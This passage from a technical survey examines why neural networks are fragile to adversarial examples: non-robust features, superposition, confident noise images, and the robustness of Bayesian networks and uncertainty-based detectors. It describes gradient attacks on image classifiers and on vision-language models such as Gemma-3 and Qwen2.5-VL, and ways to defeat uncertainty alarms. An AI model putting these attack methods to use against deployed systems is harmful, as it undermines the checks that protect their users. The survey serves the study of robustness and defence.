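which is more than $a$ and so reverses the sign. A separate argument handles the single step. This supports the looser version of the linear explanation, which needs only a slope that changes little. The theorem requires a fixed number of layers, widths that do not grow much from layer to layer and a smooth activation function, which excludes the common $\max\{0,z\}$.

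A random network has learned nothing, so reversing its output is not an error on any task. Vardi and colleagues criticize this line of work because trained networks are not random and may have lost this fragility. Still, the result shows that fragility can be present before training. If so, the harder thing to explain is why training does not remove it.

### Several sufficient causes

The theorems imply different remedies for adversarial fragility. More data of the same kind removes it in the Gaussian model but not in Frei and colleagues' clustered data, and increases it in a network that keeps fitting wrong labels. More parameters allow a network to fit noise smoothly, but gradient training may still produce a fragile one. In the computational construction, there is enough data and a robust classifier exists, but no efficient algorithm can find that classifier.

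Each theorem proves that a particular cause is enough to produce adversarial fragility under certain assumptions, but not that this cause operates in a network trained on photographs. Because the assumptions differ, several causes could be at work in one network, and only experiments on trained networks can distinguish them.

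## Experiments on what trained networks respond to

An experimenter can change one thing about a real network's training, such as its labels or the width of a layer, and see whether the fragility changes. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) changed the labels to find out whether the patterns that an attack adds to an image mean anything outside the attacked network.

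### Patterns that predict labels but break easily

For two classes labelled $+1$ and $-1$, Ilyas and colleagues define a *feature* as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean zero and variance one. A feature is useful if $\mathbb{E}[y f(x)]$ is positive. It is robustly useful if

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta} \, y f(x+\delta)\Big]$$

is also positive, where $\delta$ ranges over the changes the attacker may make. A useful feature that fails this second test is a *non-robust feature*. Suppose that $\mathbb{E}[yf(x)]=0.5$ and that an allowed change can move $f$ by 0.8 at every input. The worst-case value is then $-0.3$, so the attacker can make the feature point to the wrong class. Ordinary training has no reason to avoid such a feature, because using it lowers the average loss.

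"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" tested whether real images contain non-robust features. The experiment changed each CIFAR-10 training image slightly until a standard network assigned it to a chosen target class, then stored the altered image under that class's label. A picture of a dog that the network now classified as a frog became a training example of "frog", so nearly every label looked wrong to a person. A new network was then trained on these images and tested on unaltered photographs with their correct labels.

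Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*. When they chose target classes at random, the new network classified 62.0% of the ordinary test images correctly, compared with the 10% expected from guessing.

An attack might also leave a faint visible trace of the target class, and the new network could have learned from that. A second version of the dataset controls for this by always using the next class in the list as the target, so that every dog is labeled "frog". A network that learns the visible shape of a dog from this dataset will answer "frog" for an ordinary test image of a dog, which is wrong. It can answer correctly only by using the faint pattern that the attack adds for each class. Accuracy was still 33.4% in the replication.

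The patterns that attacks exploit therefore also occur in unaltered photographs, where they predict the label. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) reports that several groups published commentaries on the finding in the journal *Distill*, and that even the initial sceptics eventually replicated and extended it. The experiment does not show how much of an ordinary network's accuracy depends on these patterns. Ilyas and colleagues also accept that some adversarial examples may not use them.

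The clustered data of Frei and colleagues, from the previous section, contain a feature of this kind. It is the projection of the input onto the sum of the $k$ cluster centres, each multiplied by its label. The sign of this projection gives the right label in every cluster, but changing the input by a length of about $\sqrt{d/k}$ along the sum can reduce the projection to zero. The theorem about gradient training and the experiment with wrong labels are therefore compatible.

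Ilyas and colleagues also tried to remove the non-robust features. For each training image, they started from an unrelated image and adjusted its pixels until the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained network responded to it as it did to the training image. As a control, they did the same with a standard network. They then trained new networks on the resulting images in the ordinary way. The table gives the accuracies from Crawford and colleagues' replication, in which the attacker tries to force a particular wrong label.

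| Training | No attack | $\varepsilon=3/255$ | $\varepsilon=8/255$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original images, standard | 94.1% | 3.7% | 0.7% |
| Original images, adversarial | 87.8% | 83.2% | 61.6% |
| Images rebuilt from a standard network | 81.5% | 3.4% | 2.0% |
| Images rebuilt from a robust network | 84.5% | 42.2% | 2.0% |

Changing only the images makes an ordinarily trained network much more robust to the smaller attack, so the data contribute to fragility. But the benefit disappears at $8/255$. Crawford and colleagues think the non-robust features come back. They rebuilt the images again, this time from the network in the last row, and the results resembled those from a standard network. Their explanation is that a robust feature can consist of many fragile ones, and ordinary training doesn't ensure that a network combines them robustly.

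### Errors peculiar to one network

Not every adversarial example carries information about its target class. Crawford and colleagues distinguished those that do from those that don't by training four more networks with the same architecture and data as the attacked one, but different random initializations. For each successful attack, they measured how far the four networks' average prediction moved and divided this by the typical distance between predictions for real images of the two classes involved. A value near 1 means that the attack moves the other networks' average prediction about as far as a real change of class would. A value near 0 means that the attack barely moves it, and Crawford and colleagues call such an example an *adversarial bug*.

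For a standard CIFAR-10 network, the share of successful attacks that scored below 0.1 fell from 39.6% at $\varepsilon=3/255$ to 14.5% at $5/255$ and 0.2% at $8/255$. Small attacks therefore often exploit quirks of one training run, while larger ones nearly always affect the other networks too.

They also made attacks that had to fool one network while leaving the others correct, using a method from Nakkiran's 2019 reply to Ilyas and colleagues. Networks trained on these images with their target labels reached only 11.3% accuracy on ordinary test images when the targets were random and 7.8% when they were fixed, which is about the level of guessing. After a random mix of flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes, the attacked network returned to the original label for 85.7% of the examples, whereas examples from an ordinary attack kept their target label 95.1% of the time.

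Sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that searches for weights whose neighbours also have low loss, reduced one weakness without affecting the other. At $3/255$ it lowered the share of attacks scoring below 0.1 from 39.6% to 16.2%. But the smallest change that manipulated the features shared by the networks stayed at 0.013 per pixel value on average, compared with 0.051 for an adversarially trained network. This difference in effect is better evidence for two mechanisms than the scores alone, because the scores form a continuum. The scores also depend on four networks of one architecture, so a pattern counted as shared may be specific to that architecture.

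### More features than dimensions

Neither experiment explains why a change to one pattern should disturb a decision about another. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) propose that this happens because networks represent more features than their layers have dimensions. There is considerable evidence that networks represent many features as directions in the space of a layer's activations. A layer with $m$ units can have at most $m$ directions at right angles to one another. If it represents more than $m$ features, some directions must overlap, so activating one feature partly activates or suppresses others. This is called *superposition*. It does little harm on ordinary inputs because few features are active at once, but an attacker can activate many of them slightly.

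A network with two hidden units and four classes shows the effect. The input contains an amount of evidence for each class, and the correct label is the class with the most. Let the network store the four classes as the directions right, up, left and down in a plane. Evidence for class 3 then cancels evidence for class 1, and evidence for class 4 cancels evidence for class 2. The scores for the first two classes are

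$$z_1=a_1-a_3,\qquad z_2=a_2-a_4 .$$

If the evidence is $(1,\,0.8,\,0.2,\,0.2)$, the scores are 0.8 and 0.6, and the network correctly predicts class 1. Changing each amount by 0.06 gives $(0.94,\,0.86,\,0.26,\,0.14)$. Class 1 still has the most evidence, but the scores are 0.68 and 0.72, so the network predicts class 2. With four hidden units, each class could have its own direction, and no attack could change the network's answer without changing the correct label.

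Stevinson and colleagues trained networks on a larger version of this task, where they could recompute the correct label after every attack. With as many hidden units as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. With two hidden units, accuracy under attack fell from 98.7% for two classes to 11.1% for eight. With five, it fell from 92.0% for five classes to 33.5% for twenty. For a linear network the best change to the input, measured by Euclidean length, is proportional to

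$$W_e^\top(w_t-w_s),$$

where $W_e$ maps the input to the hidden layer, and $w_s$ and $w_t$ are the directions from which the network reads the original and target classes. The attacks they found by gradient descent had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with this prediction, compared with zero for random directions.

They then varied how strongly evidence for different classes tended to occur together in the training data. When all the evidence was independent, networks with different random starts arranged the classes differently, and only 5% of attacks on one network worked on another. When evidence for pairs of classes occurred together, 33% of attacks transferred. When the data linked all the classes in a ring, the networks arranged them in nearly the same way, and 98% transferred. Attacks rarely transfer when the data don't determine how a network arranges the classes, because the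 arrangement then depends on the random start.

The evidence from image classifiers is weaker. Stevinson and colleagues inserted a narrow layer before the final scores of a vision transformer, a type of network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. They compared the actual changes in uninvolved classes' scores under attack with the changes predicted from the overlaps between class directions. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.89 with two units in the narrow layer and 0.16 with ten. Some correlation is almost guaranteed, because any attack that moves the last layer's activations along $w_t-w_s$ must change the score of another class $c$ in proportion to $w_c^\top(w_t-w_s)$. The overlaps may therefore describe an attack's side effects without explaining why the attack succeeds.

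Widening the layer from two to ten units also did little for robustness. The average overlap between class directions fell from 0.61 to 0.12, but accuracy under an attack of size $2/255$ rose only from 11.5% to 13.8%. Accuracy without an attack rose from 57.6% to 89.1%, so the wider network lost a larger share of its correct answers under attack. Stevinson and colleagues cite the small gain in accuracy under attack as evidence that vulnerability is not simply a lack of capacity. It is also evidence against superposition in the last layer as the main cause, although interference in earlier layers could still matter. They claim only that superposition is sufficient for fragility, not that it is necessary.

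Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the reverse direction. In small networks that had to reconstruct 100 features from 20 hidden units, adversarial training reduced superposition. They could not measure superposition directly in ResNet18, a standard image network, so they used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that tries to rebuild a layer's activations from a few entries in a large learned dictionary. The autoencoder made smaller errors on more robust networks. Gorton and Lewis know of no explanation other than reduced superposition. But a robust network that ignored non-robust features would also leave the autoencoder fewer features to reconstruct, so the result does not favour superposition over the account of Ilyas and colleagues.

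### Inputs that a network classifies with confidence

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, look at the whole input space instead of a network's layers. For each class they define the network's *perceptual manifold* as the set of all inputs to which it gives that class with a probability above 0.9. To sample this set, they start from random noise and change the pixels to raise the probability of the class, stopping when it passes 0.9. They summarise the spread of the samples with the participation ratio,

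$$\frac{\big(\sum_j\lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j\lambda_j^2},$$

where the $\lambda_j$ are the variances along the principal directions of the samples. The ratio is 1 if all the variation lies along one direction and equals the number of pixel values if the variation is equal in all directions.

For a standard CIFAR-10 network it was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072. For the real images of a class it was about 10. Salvatore and colleagues argue that a set with so many dimensions fills most of the input space, so every image lies close to every class. They compared 18 networks, and those with higher robust accuracy had lower dimensions:

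- A standard network with 0% robust accuracy at $8/255$ had a dimension of about 3,060.
- In a network with 43% robust accuracy, the dimension ranged from 1,397 for dogs to 3,016 for frogs.
- The most robust networks averaged about 250. In one with 71% robust accuracy, the dimension for deer was only 80, and some of the samples were recognisable as deer.

A second estimate of dimension, based on distances between neighbouring samples, gave the same ordering. The trend also held on ImageNet, where a standard network's dimension exceeded 130,000 out of a possible 150,528.

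The participation ratio measures how evenly the samples spread, which differs between sets that all have the same dimension in the strict sense. If a network's output is continuous, any non-empty set of inputs with confidence above 0.9 contains a small ball, so it has all 3,072 dimensions whether or not the network is robust. The images that people recognise as cats also form a full-dimensional set, since a cat remains a cat after any small change to its pixels.

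That spread depends on the sampling method. The CIFAR-10 estimates use a million samples, and a million images of pure random noise would give a participation ratio of about 3,063. A result of 3,060 would be expected if the procedure stopped close to where it started, because a tiny change to the image is enough to make a fragile network confident. A robust network requires a larger change in a more structured direction, which lowers the ratio. The ratio may therefore correlate with robust accuracy because both measure the same fragility.

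Salvatore and colleagues use a geometric model to make a causal argument. They treat the confident set as an ellipsoid in 3,072 dimensions and find that the squared distance from a random point to the set falls from about 500 to about 50 as the set's dimension grows. The model gives the direction of the effect but not its size, because a squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7.1, while an attack that changes every pixel value by $8/255$ has a length of only 1.74.

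The samples show that networks classify noise with high confidence, even though their training images contain no information about it. The uncertainty hypothesis requires the same to be true of adversarial versions of photographs, which the samples do not show.

### Two tests of the uncertainty hypothesis

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019) found adversarial examples on the *data manifold*, the small part of pixel space that photographs occupy. The simplest form of the hypothesis, that networks fail on adversarial inputs because these lie far from the training data, therefore can't be the whole explanation. Salvatore and colleagues cite the result against explanations based only on leaving the manifold. The result is unsurprising given the cap argument in the previous section, in which the inputs and the nearby errors lie on the same sphere.

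The finding does not show that most adversarial examples lie on the manifold. Stevinson and colleagues expect attacks on superposed features to leave the manifold, because natural images do not activate features in the necessary combinations. A point can also lie on the manifold but in a region with few training examples, so the finding does not rule out a subtler version of the hypothesis.

The other test concerns procedural uncertainty. If the random start and the order of the data were the only cause of fragility, an attack on one network should not affect another trained separately. Crawford and colleagues found otherwise for larger attacks. At $8/255$, 99.8% of successful attacks moved the other networks' average prediction by at least a tenth of the distance between real classes. This is a looser standard than making every network give the same wrong label, but it is enough to reject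 a purely procedural cause. At $3/255$, about 40% of attacks had less effect than that, so procedural uncertainty explains part of the fragility at this size. Sampling also matters, since Szegedy and colleagues found that attacks did not always transfer between networks trained on different halves of a dataset.

According to Ilyas and colleagues, adversarial examples transfer between networks because networks trained on similar data learn the same non-robust patterns, and a change to those patterns affects all of them. An ensemble can detect an adversarial example that exploits a flaw in only one member, because the other members still give the right answer. It may miss a change to a shared feature, because its members may all make the same error.

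Non-robust features are consistent with the uncertainty hypothesis, even though they show that the wrong answer has support in the data. In ordinary photographs, the visible shape and the faint pattern nearly always agree. An adversarial image of a dog combines the shape of a dog with the pattern of a frog, and the training set contains almost no examples that show which should decide the label. A learner that gave weight to both rules would therefore be uncertain. Separately trained networks mostly give the same answer instead, which reflects a shared bias of the training method rather than decisive evidence in the data.

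### Vision-language models

Training on far more data, with captions instead of a fixed list of labels, has not removed the problem in the models tested so far. CLIP, which is trained to match images with captions, gives each image and caption pair a similarity score. Real photographs score about 0.3 with a simple matching caption, and random noise scores about 0.25. Salvatore and colleagues started from noise and adjusted the pixels until the score reached 0.6. The results still looked like noise to people, and the method worked as well when the caption was a string of random letters as when it was "a photo of a bedroom".

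These images have no correct label, so they are not adversarial examples in the strict sense. Stevinson and colleagues attacked real photographs on a related open model, changing each pixel value by at most 0.02. They kept only images on which the attack succeeded, 10,000 in total, so their figures do not give the attack's success rate. Random noise left the model's answer correct in 98% of cases.

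Models that write text about an image are vulnerable too. In *On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models*, Krishnamurthy Ramanaik, Callies and colleagues (2026) attacked Gemma-3, Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-1.5, three open models with four to seven billion parameters. They asked each model what 100 ImageNet photographs showed, and allowed changes of between 0.002 and 0.005 per pixel value. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the largest change is slightly more than one of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file. The attacker knew all the weights and used 1,000 gradient steps per image.

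Their attack pushes the model's internal activations towards directions that its weight matrices almost erase, so the model loses information about the image as it produces the description. With the smallest perturbations, the descriptions kept roughly their original meaning under every attack tested. Larger perturbations moved them further from the originals, most of all for Qwen2.5-VL, which also had the largest share of these nearly erased directions. The experiments covered only three models, which is too few to establish a link between that share and how far the descriptions move.

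The study scores each description by its similarity to the one the model gave before the attack. A harmless change of wording therefore also counts as damage, and the scores do not measure how often a description became false. The study shows that almost invisible changes can still disrupt these open models when the attacker has their weights. It does not test larger models or an attacker who can only send queries.

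## Attacks on Bayesian networks and on uncertainty estimates

Separately trained networks often give the same wrong label to an adversarial image, even where the training data are also consistent with another label. A Bayesian neural network might do better because it averages the predictions of many networks, including some that fit the data but that ordinary training would be unlikely to find. If these networks disagree about an adversarial image, the averaged prediction will have low confidence, and if most of them classify it correctly, the attack will fail. Several groups went further and claimed that Bayesian networks resist attacks without any special training. Two theorems partly support this claim, but only under strong conditions.

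### Gal and Smith's conditions

Gal and Smith (2018), in *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples*, proved that an idealised Bayesian network cannot have adversarial examples. They count only confident predictions. Suppose a prediction is confident if its probability is above 0.9. An input is then adversarial if it lies far from the training data but still gets a confident label, or if a small change turns one confident label into another. A wrong answer at 60% confidence does not count. The theorem, stated for two classes, has four premises:

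- No training image has two different labels.
- The network has the same invariances as the data. If moving an object slightly to the left never changes the true label, it must not change the network's output either.
- Every network in the average fits the training set perfectly, along with every version of it that those transformations can produce, and the output varies continuously with the input.
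- Epistemic uncertainty, measured by mutual information, is above a fixed level everywhere except in a small ball around each of these training points.

The proof uses the continuity of the output, which gives each training point a ball around it in which the averaged prediction stays confident and correct. Outside the balls, the mutual information must exceed 0.325 nats, the entropy of a prediction of 0.9 against 0.1. The entropy of the averaged prediction is at least as large as the mutual information, so it also exceeds 0.325 nats, and the confidence is below 0.9. Every input therefore gets either a confident, correct label or a low-confidence one.

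A network could meet the last premise by being uncertain about everything except its training images, which would make it useless. The invariances are meant to prevent this. Gal and Smith give the example of a dataset of two concentric spheres, each forming one class. A network whose output doesn't change under rotation needs only one training point from each sphere to classify every point on both correctly. The geometric theorem about spheres does not apply to this network, because it makes no errors on them. Without the invariance, the network would be uncertain about nearly every new point. Gal and Smith acknowledge that it is very difficult to define which transformations leave a photograph's label unchanged.

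The argument depends mostly on the last premise, which comes close to assuming the conclusion. Gal and Smith acknowledge that they do not prove such a network exists, and they note that under some priors uncertainty rises too slowly away from the data, or not at all. Exact inference alone does not guarantee the premise. The exact Bayesian learner in Schmidt and colleagues' Gaussian model has log-odds that are linear in the input, so its confidence can keep growing far from any example. Ignorance is also not enough to satisfy the premise. A learner that assigns equal plausibility to every probability from 0 to 1 has a mutual information of only 0.193 nats, which is too low, even though its average prediction of one half would be harmless.

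The theorem also does not guarantee robust accuracy. The balls may be tiny, so an attacker might still be able to push any photograph into a region where the network gives no confident answer.

To test the idea, Gal and Smith built a set of artificial digits whose true probability density they could compute. They trained a generative network on handwritten digits, kept the regions that produce 0s, 1s and 4s, and drew 5,000 training images from them. As an attack on an ordinary network altered images, their density fell. A small convolutional network trained with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo had higher epistemic uncertainty where the density was lower. The table shows how often an attack, or random noise of the same size, changed the predicted label.

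| Network | Attack, size 0.1 | Noise, size 0.1 | Attack, size 0.2 | Noise, size 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | 14% | 10% | 32% | 23% |
| Ordinary | 52% | 3% | 97% | 3% |

The attack was little more effective than noise against the Bayesian network, but noise harmed that network far more than it harmed the ordinary one. The images also vary along only two underlying dimensions, so inputs that lie off the data are much easier to detect than they would be with photographs.

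When Gal and Smith replaced Hamiltonian Monte Carlo with Monte Carlo dropout, they found "holes" far from the data where the uncertainty was close to zero. They concluded that approximate inference was the main obstacle and that better approximations were needed.

### Gradients that cancel on average

*On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks* (Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues, 2022) presents a second theorem, about the gradients that most attacks follow. A network can learn the right answer for every possible photograph and still vary wildly as inputs move away from the data manifold, which in this case is the set of all such photographs. If the network has zero loss everywhere on the manifold, the loss cannot change along it, so any gradient must be perpendicular to it. The paper shows that for any infinitely wide network of this kind, there is another that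 fits the data equally well and has the opposite gradient. If the posterior gives both networks the same weight, their gradients cancel in the average.

In a preliminary version from 2020, the group only conjectured that the posterior does this. The later paper proves it for infinitely wide networks with Gaussian priors, on the assumption that the data lie in a linear subspace, such as a plane in three-dimensional space. An infinitely wide Bayesian network of this kind is equivalent to a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions whose values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. In the simplest case, its average prediction after training on inputs $x_1,\dots,x_n$ has the form

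$$m(x)=\sum_i a_i\,g(x\cdot x_i)$$

for some numbers $a_i$ and a smooth function $g$. The slope of $m$ in a direction $v$ is

$$\sum_i a_i\,g'(x\cdot x_i)\,(v\cdot x_i).$$

If $v$ is perpendicular to the subspace, every $v\cdot x_i$ is zero, and so is the slope. This part of the result holds for a training set of any size. The slope of the loss along the subspace is zero only if the loss is also zero there, and the result relies on the large-data limit for that.

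A toy example shows what averaging over networks could achieve. Let each input have two coordinates, with the second always zero in training. Suppose the data fix the log-odds of the correct label at 3 for some input, so every network predicts that label with a confidence of 0.95. Away from the data, the log-odds are $3+wx_2$, where $w$ varies between networks with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10. An attacker who knows one network's $w$ can typically flip its label by changing $x_2$ by about 0.3. At $x_2=1$, 38% of the networks give the wrong label, but the averaged prediction is still correct, with a confidence of about 0.62. An accurate Bayesian learner should behave this way if adversarial inputs lie where the data do not determine the label.

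A zero average gradient is much weaker than this, because it describes only an infinitesimal step, while an attacker takes steps of a fixed size. The score $1-10t^2$ has zero slope at $t=0$ but is negative by $t=0.32$. This sign change can't happen for a Gaussian process with a squared-exponential kernel, which is a common choice. At distance $t$ from the subspace, the average is the value on the subspace times $e^{-t^2/2\ell^2}$, where $\ell$ is a fixed length scale, and this factor is always positive. The theorem doesn't rule out a sign change for other kernels. Photographs also don't form a linear subspace, although Bortolussi and colleagues expect the cancellation to hold approximately when only nearby training points influence a prediction.

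The gradients also do not cancel completely in practice, because they vary between networks and any working system averages a finite number of them. With 100 independent samples, the leftover gradient is about a tenth the size of a single network's. Bortolussi and colleagues themselves point out that an attack that uses only the sign of the gradient takes a full-sized step however small the gradient is.

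Gradients can also vanish because of rounding, even without averaging. If the score for one class exceeds the others by 200, single-precision arithmetic rounds its softmax output to exactly 1. The computed gradient of the loss is then zero, even though a misclassified input may lie close by.

Bortolussi and colleagues tested the prediction on networks of finite width. On a regression problem with data along a line, a network with 512 hidden units trained with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo had an average gradient of 0.013 away from the line, compared with 0.123 for ordinary training. They then attacked networks trained on handwritten digits with changes of up to 0.1 per pixel. The repeated gradient attack failed on 86.4% of test images for Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, 50.8% for variational inference and 33.4% for ordinary training. The Hamiltonian Monte Carlo network was also the least accurate without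 an attack, at 91.4% compared with 98.4% for the ordinary network. An attack that estimates the gradient from queries to the network was also less successful against Bayesian networks.

### Attacking four kinds of Bayesian network

In *Attacking Bayes*, Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024) tested the claim that Bayesian networks are inherently robust. They used three tasks: labelling images correctly under attack, detecting attacked images by their high uncertainty, and detecting unfamiliar kinds of images when an attacker tries to disguise them.

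They compared four inference methods: Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, Monte Carlo dropout, variational inference over the weights, and function-space variational inference, which works with the distribution over the functions that the network computes. The attacker knew the model and could draw samples from its posterior. Each attack took 40 gradient steps, with ten posterior samples per step, and the final prediction averaged 100 samples. The attacker could change each pixel by up to 0.3 for handwritten digits, 0.1 for Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and $8/255$ for CIFAR-10. The table gives accuracy in per cent before and after the attack, for a small convolutional network on the first two datasets and a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

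| Method | Digits | Attacked | Clothing | Attacked | CIFAR-10 | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 99.3 | 0.6 | 92.3 | 6.7 | – | – |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 99.4 | 0.5 | 93.0 | 5.4 | 94.1 | 4.2 |
| Variational, weights | 99.2 | 0.6 | 92.6 | 5.5 | 94.8 | 5.3 |
| Variational, functions | 99.3 | 0.6 | 92.6 | 5.5 | 93.5 | 5.2 |
| Ordinary network | 99.3 | 1.1 | 92.3 | 8.0 | 93.5 | 4.7 |

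Every method's accuracy fell below the 10% expected from guessing. Feng and colleagues also varied the size of the attack and the training settings, because a large attack could hide real differences between the methods. At smaller sizes the results depended heavily on the random seed and the settings, but the Bayesian networks showed no marked advantage.

The evidence against inherent robustness is strong for the three approximate methods but weaker for exact Bayesian inference. The Hamiltonian Monte Carlo network had only about 100,000 parameters and was trained on only 10,000 images. The sampler discarded its first 100 samples and kept the next 100, taking 20 steps of size 0.001 for each, so it may have explored only a small part of the posterior. The paper also gives two figures for the network's accuracy on unattacked digits, 99.3% in the main results and about 96% in the appendix. Feng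 and colleagues leave open how larger networks would behave with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. They do not dispute the theorem about gradients in the infinite limit, but they do dispute that the limit explains anything about the networks people can train.

### Errors in the earlier studies

Feng and colleagues re-examined four papers with public code and found that the attack in each was weaker than it should have been. They traced most of the apparent robustness to three mistakes.

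One error was to apply the softmax twice. A Bayesian network averages probabilities, so its output has already passed through the softmax, but standard attack software is designed for raw scores and applies the softmax again. If a network gives one of ten classes a probability of 1, the second softmax turns this into 0.23, with 0.085 for each of the others. The loss the attack maximizes can then vary only between 1.46 and 2.46, whereas the true log loss has no upper limit.

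Another was to attack the average loss of the individual networks instead of the loss of their averaged prediction. Suppose three networks give the correct one of two labels probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.000001. The third is already wrong, so the attacker needs to change one of the others. But the gradient of the average loss gives the third network ten times the weight of either of the others, while the gradient of the averaged prediction's loss puts almost all the weight on the two that are still right.

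The third mistake was numerical. Feng and colleagues found that, in the code for the vanishing-gradient papers, very large scores had made the computed gradients exactly zero for many images. After they rescaled the scores and corrected the other two mistakes, accuracy on attacked digits fell from the reported 97.0% to 2.2% for Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and from 93.8% to 0.1% for variational inference.

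The corrected figures are for changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, so they do not replace the results that Bortolussi and colleagues report at 0.1. But their method also sums the gradients of the individual networks' losses, so the same doubt applies to their results. It applies less to the query-based attack, although outputs saturated at 0 or 1 could hinder that attack too.

In 2021, Zhang and colleagues added a penalty to the training of Bayesian networks and reported improved robustness. Their attack followed the gradient of one randomly chosen network and used a step size far larger than the permitted change. With changes of up to 0.16 per pixel, accuracy under the repeated gradient attack was 11.4% with their settings and 4.2% with corrected ones. Gal and Smith's experiment has a similar weakness, because it drew a single new network from the posterior for each gradient. Accumulating gradients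 over several steps partly compensates for this, but the attack's low success rate is not reliable evidence of robustness.

### Putting the attacker into the model

An exact Bayesian learner can be confidently wrong under attack because its model assumes that nobody tampers with the inputs, so one remedy is to change that assumption. Several groups have combined Bayesian networks with adversarial training by replacing the training images with attacked ones, but Feng and colleagues object that the result no longer approximates the posterior of the original model. Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness*, add that one early scheme, Bayesian Adversarial Learning, alternates between two conditional distributions that do not belong to any single joint distribution.

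Arce and colleagues instead model the attacker with a probability distribution $p(x'\mid x,w)$, the chance that an attacker facing a network with weights $w$ turns the clean input $x$ into $x'$. The spread of this distribution expresses uncertainty about what the attacker will do. This approach leads to two defences.

The first works when the network is in use. It treats the clean input as unknown and averages over what it might have been:

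$$p(y\mid x',D)=\mathbb E_{w\mid D}\,\mathbb E_{x\mid x',w}\big[p(y\mid x,w)\big].$$

In the simplest version, the candidates for $x$ are the training images. If the assumed attacker is ten times as likely to have made $x'$ from one dog image as from one frog image, the network's prediction for the dog image gets ten times the weight. An "online" variant also gives more weight to sampled networks that make the observed input more probable. Both variants need access to the training set and to the attacker's probabilities, which often can't be computed for a realistic attack.

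The second defence works during training. It replaces each example's likelihood with an average over the versions of the example that the attacker might produce,

$$\mathbb E_{x'\sim p(\cdot\mid x_i,w)}\big[p(y_i\mid x',w)\big],$$

and then fits the posterior by variational inference. If the attacker has only one possible move and one keeps a single set of weights, this reduces to ordinary adversarial training.

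Arce and colleagues tested both defences on handwritten digits with changes of up to 2 in Euclidean length. The last column of the table shows accuracy under an attack that first targets the label and then the uncertainty.

| Defence | No attack | Repeated gradient attack | Attack on label, then uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 6% | 53% |
| Adversarial training, one-step attacks | 87% | 14% | 60% |
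| The same with random noise added to each attack | 96% | 67% | 84% |
| Mixture of attacks | 97% | 70% | 87% |
| Attacker learned by a second network | 96% | 60% | 83% |
| Clean input inferred, online variant | 89% | 81% | 84% |

In the table's first row, a Bayesian network without a defence again fails almost completely, which independently supports Feng and colleagues. Modelling the attacker helps a great deal. The three versions that do this during training keep 96% or 97% accuracy on ordinary digits, while inferring the clean input lowers it to 89%.

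It is harder to tell how much of the gain comes from the uncertainty about the attacker, because the adversarial training in the comparison uses one-step attacks and its 14% accuracy is suspiciously low. With full adversarial training, Mądry and colleagues reached 89% on digits under their strongest white-box attack, although they measured changes by a different norm. A comparison with that stronger method would be more informative.

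Inferring the clean input gave the highest accuracy under the repeated gradient attack but poor probability estimates. The method's log loss on unattacked digits was 3.46, while spreading probability evenly over the ten digits would give 2.30, so its mistakes must have been extremely confident. Its accuracy under attack is weak evidence of robustness unless the attacker accounted for the inference step.

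The approach also works for regression. Arce and colleagues predicted wine quality and the energy efficiency of buildings. On the wine data, the repeated gradient attack raised the typical error of an undefended network from 0.75 to 15.19. The error rose from 0.76 to 6.46 with one-step adversarial training, but only from 0.79 to 0.90 with a learned attacker in training. The advantage was smaller on the energy data, where the error was 3.71 with the learned attacker and 6.26 with one-step adversarial training.

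### Uncertainty as an alarm

A network that misclassifies adversarial images would be less dangerous if it were unsure about them, because a person could then check every uncertain case. Early results were encouraging. Gal and Smith tried to use mutual information to separate attacked photographs of cats and dogs from ordinary ones. The probability that an attacked image had higher mutual information than an ordinary one was 0.63 for one dropout network and 0.77 for an ensemble of five, where 0.5 is chance.

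In a separate 2018 study, Smith and Gal reported that the epistemic uncertainty of a dropout network could help detect attacks on the same kind of photograph. Feng and colleagues found three faults in the study's code. The double softmax had weakened the attack. The network normalised each image using statistics of its batch, and each batch contained only clean, only noisy or only attacked images, so the statistics revealed which type an image was. The code had also clipped the pixel values of the noisy control images, which ran from 0 to 255, to between 0 and 1, which made those images nearly identical and the network's uncertainty about them very low. Once Feng and colleagues corrected these faults, detection was no better than chance, and epistemic uncertainty had no advantage over total uncertainty.

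Their own detection tests used equal numbers of clean and attacked images. They discarded the most uncertain inputs first, measured accuracy on the rest, and averaged the result over all discard rates from 0 to 99%. Discarding at random gives 50%. They put the best and worst possible scores at 87.5% and 12.5%, but these figures assume that accuracy changes linearly with the discard rate. The correct limits are about 85% and 15%.

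For the third task, they mixed familiar images with images of a different kind, such as digits with clothing, and let the attacker lower the model's uncertainty about the unfamiliar ones. For CIFAR-10, the unfamiliar images are photographs of house numbers. The table gives the scores for both tasks.

| Data and method | Detecting attacked images | Detecting unfamiliar images, no attack | Detecting unfamiliar images, attacked |
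|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 60.2% | 83.9% | 47.2% |
| Digits, Monte Carlo dropout | 27.3% | 83.9% | 20.0% |
| Digits, variational, weights | 20.3% | 83.9% | 18.0% |
| Digits, variational, functions | 17.5% | 84.1% | 15.5% |
| CIFAR-10, Monte Carlo dropout | 19.7% | 77.5% | 15.3% |
| CIFAR-10, variational, weights | 19.9% | 79.2% | 15.3% |
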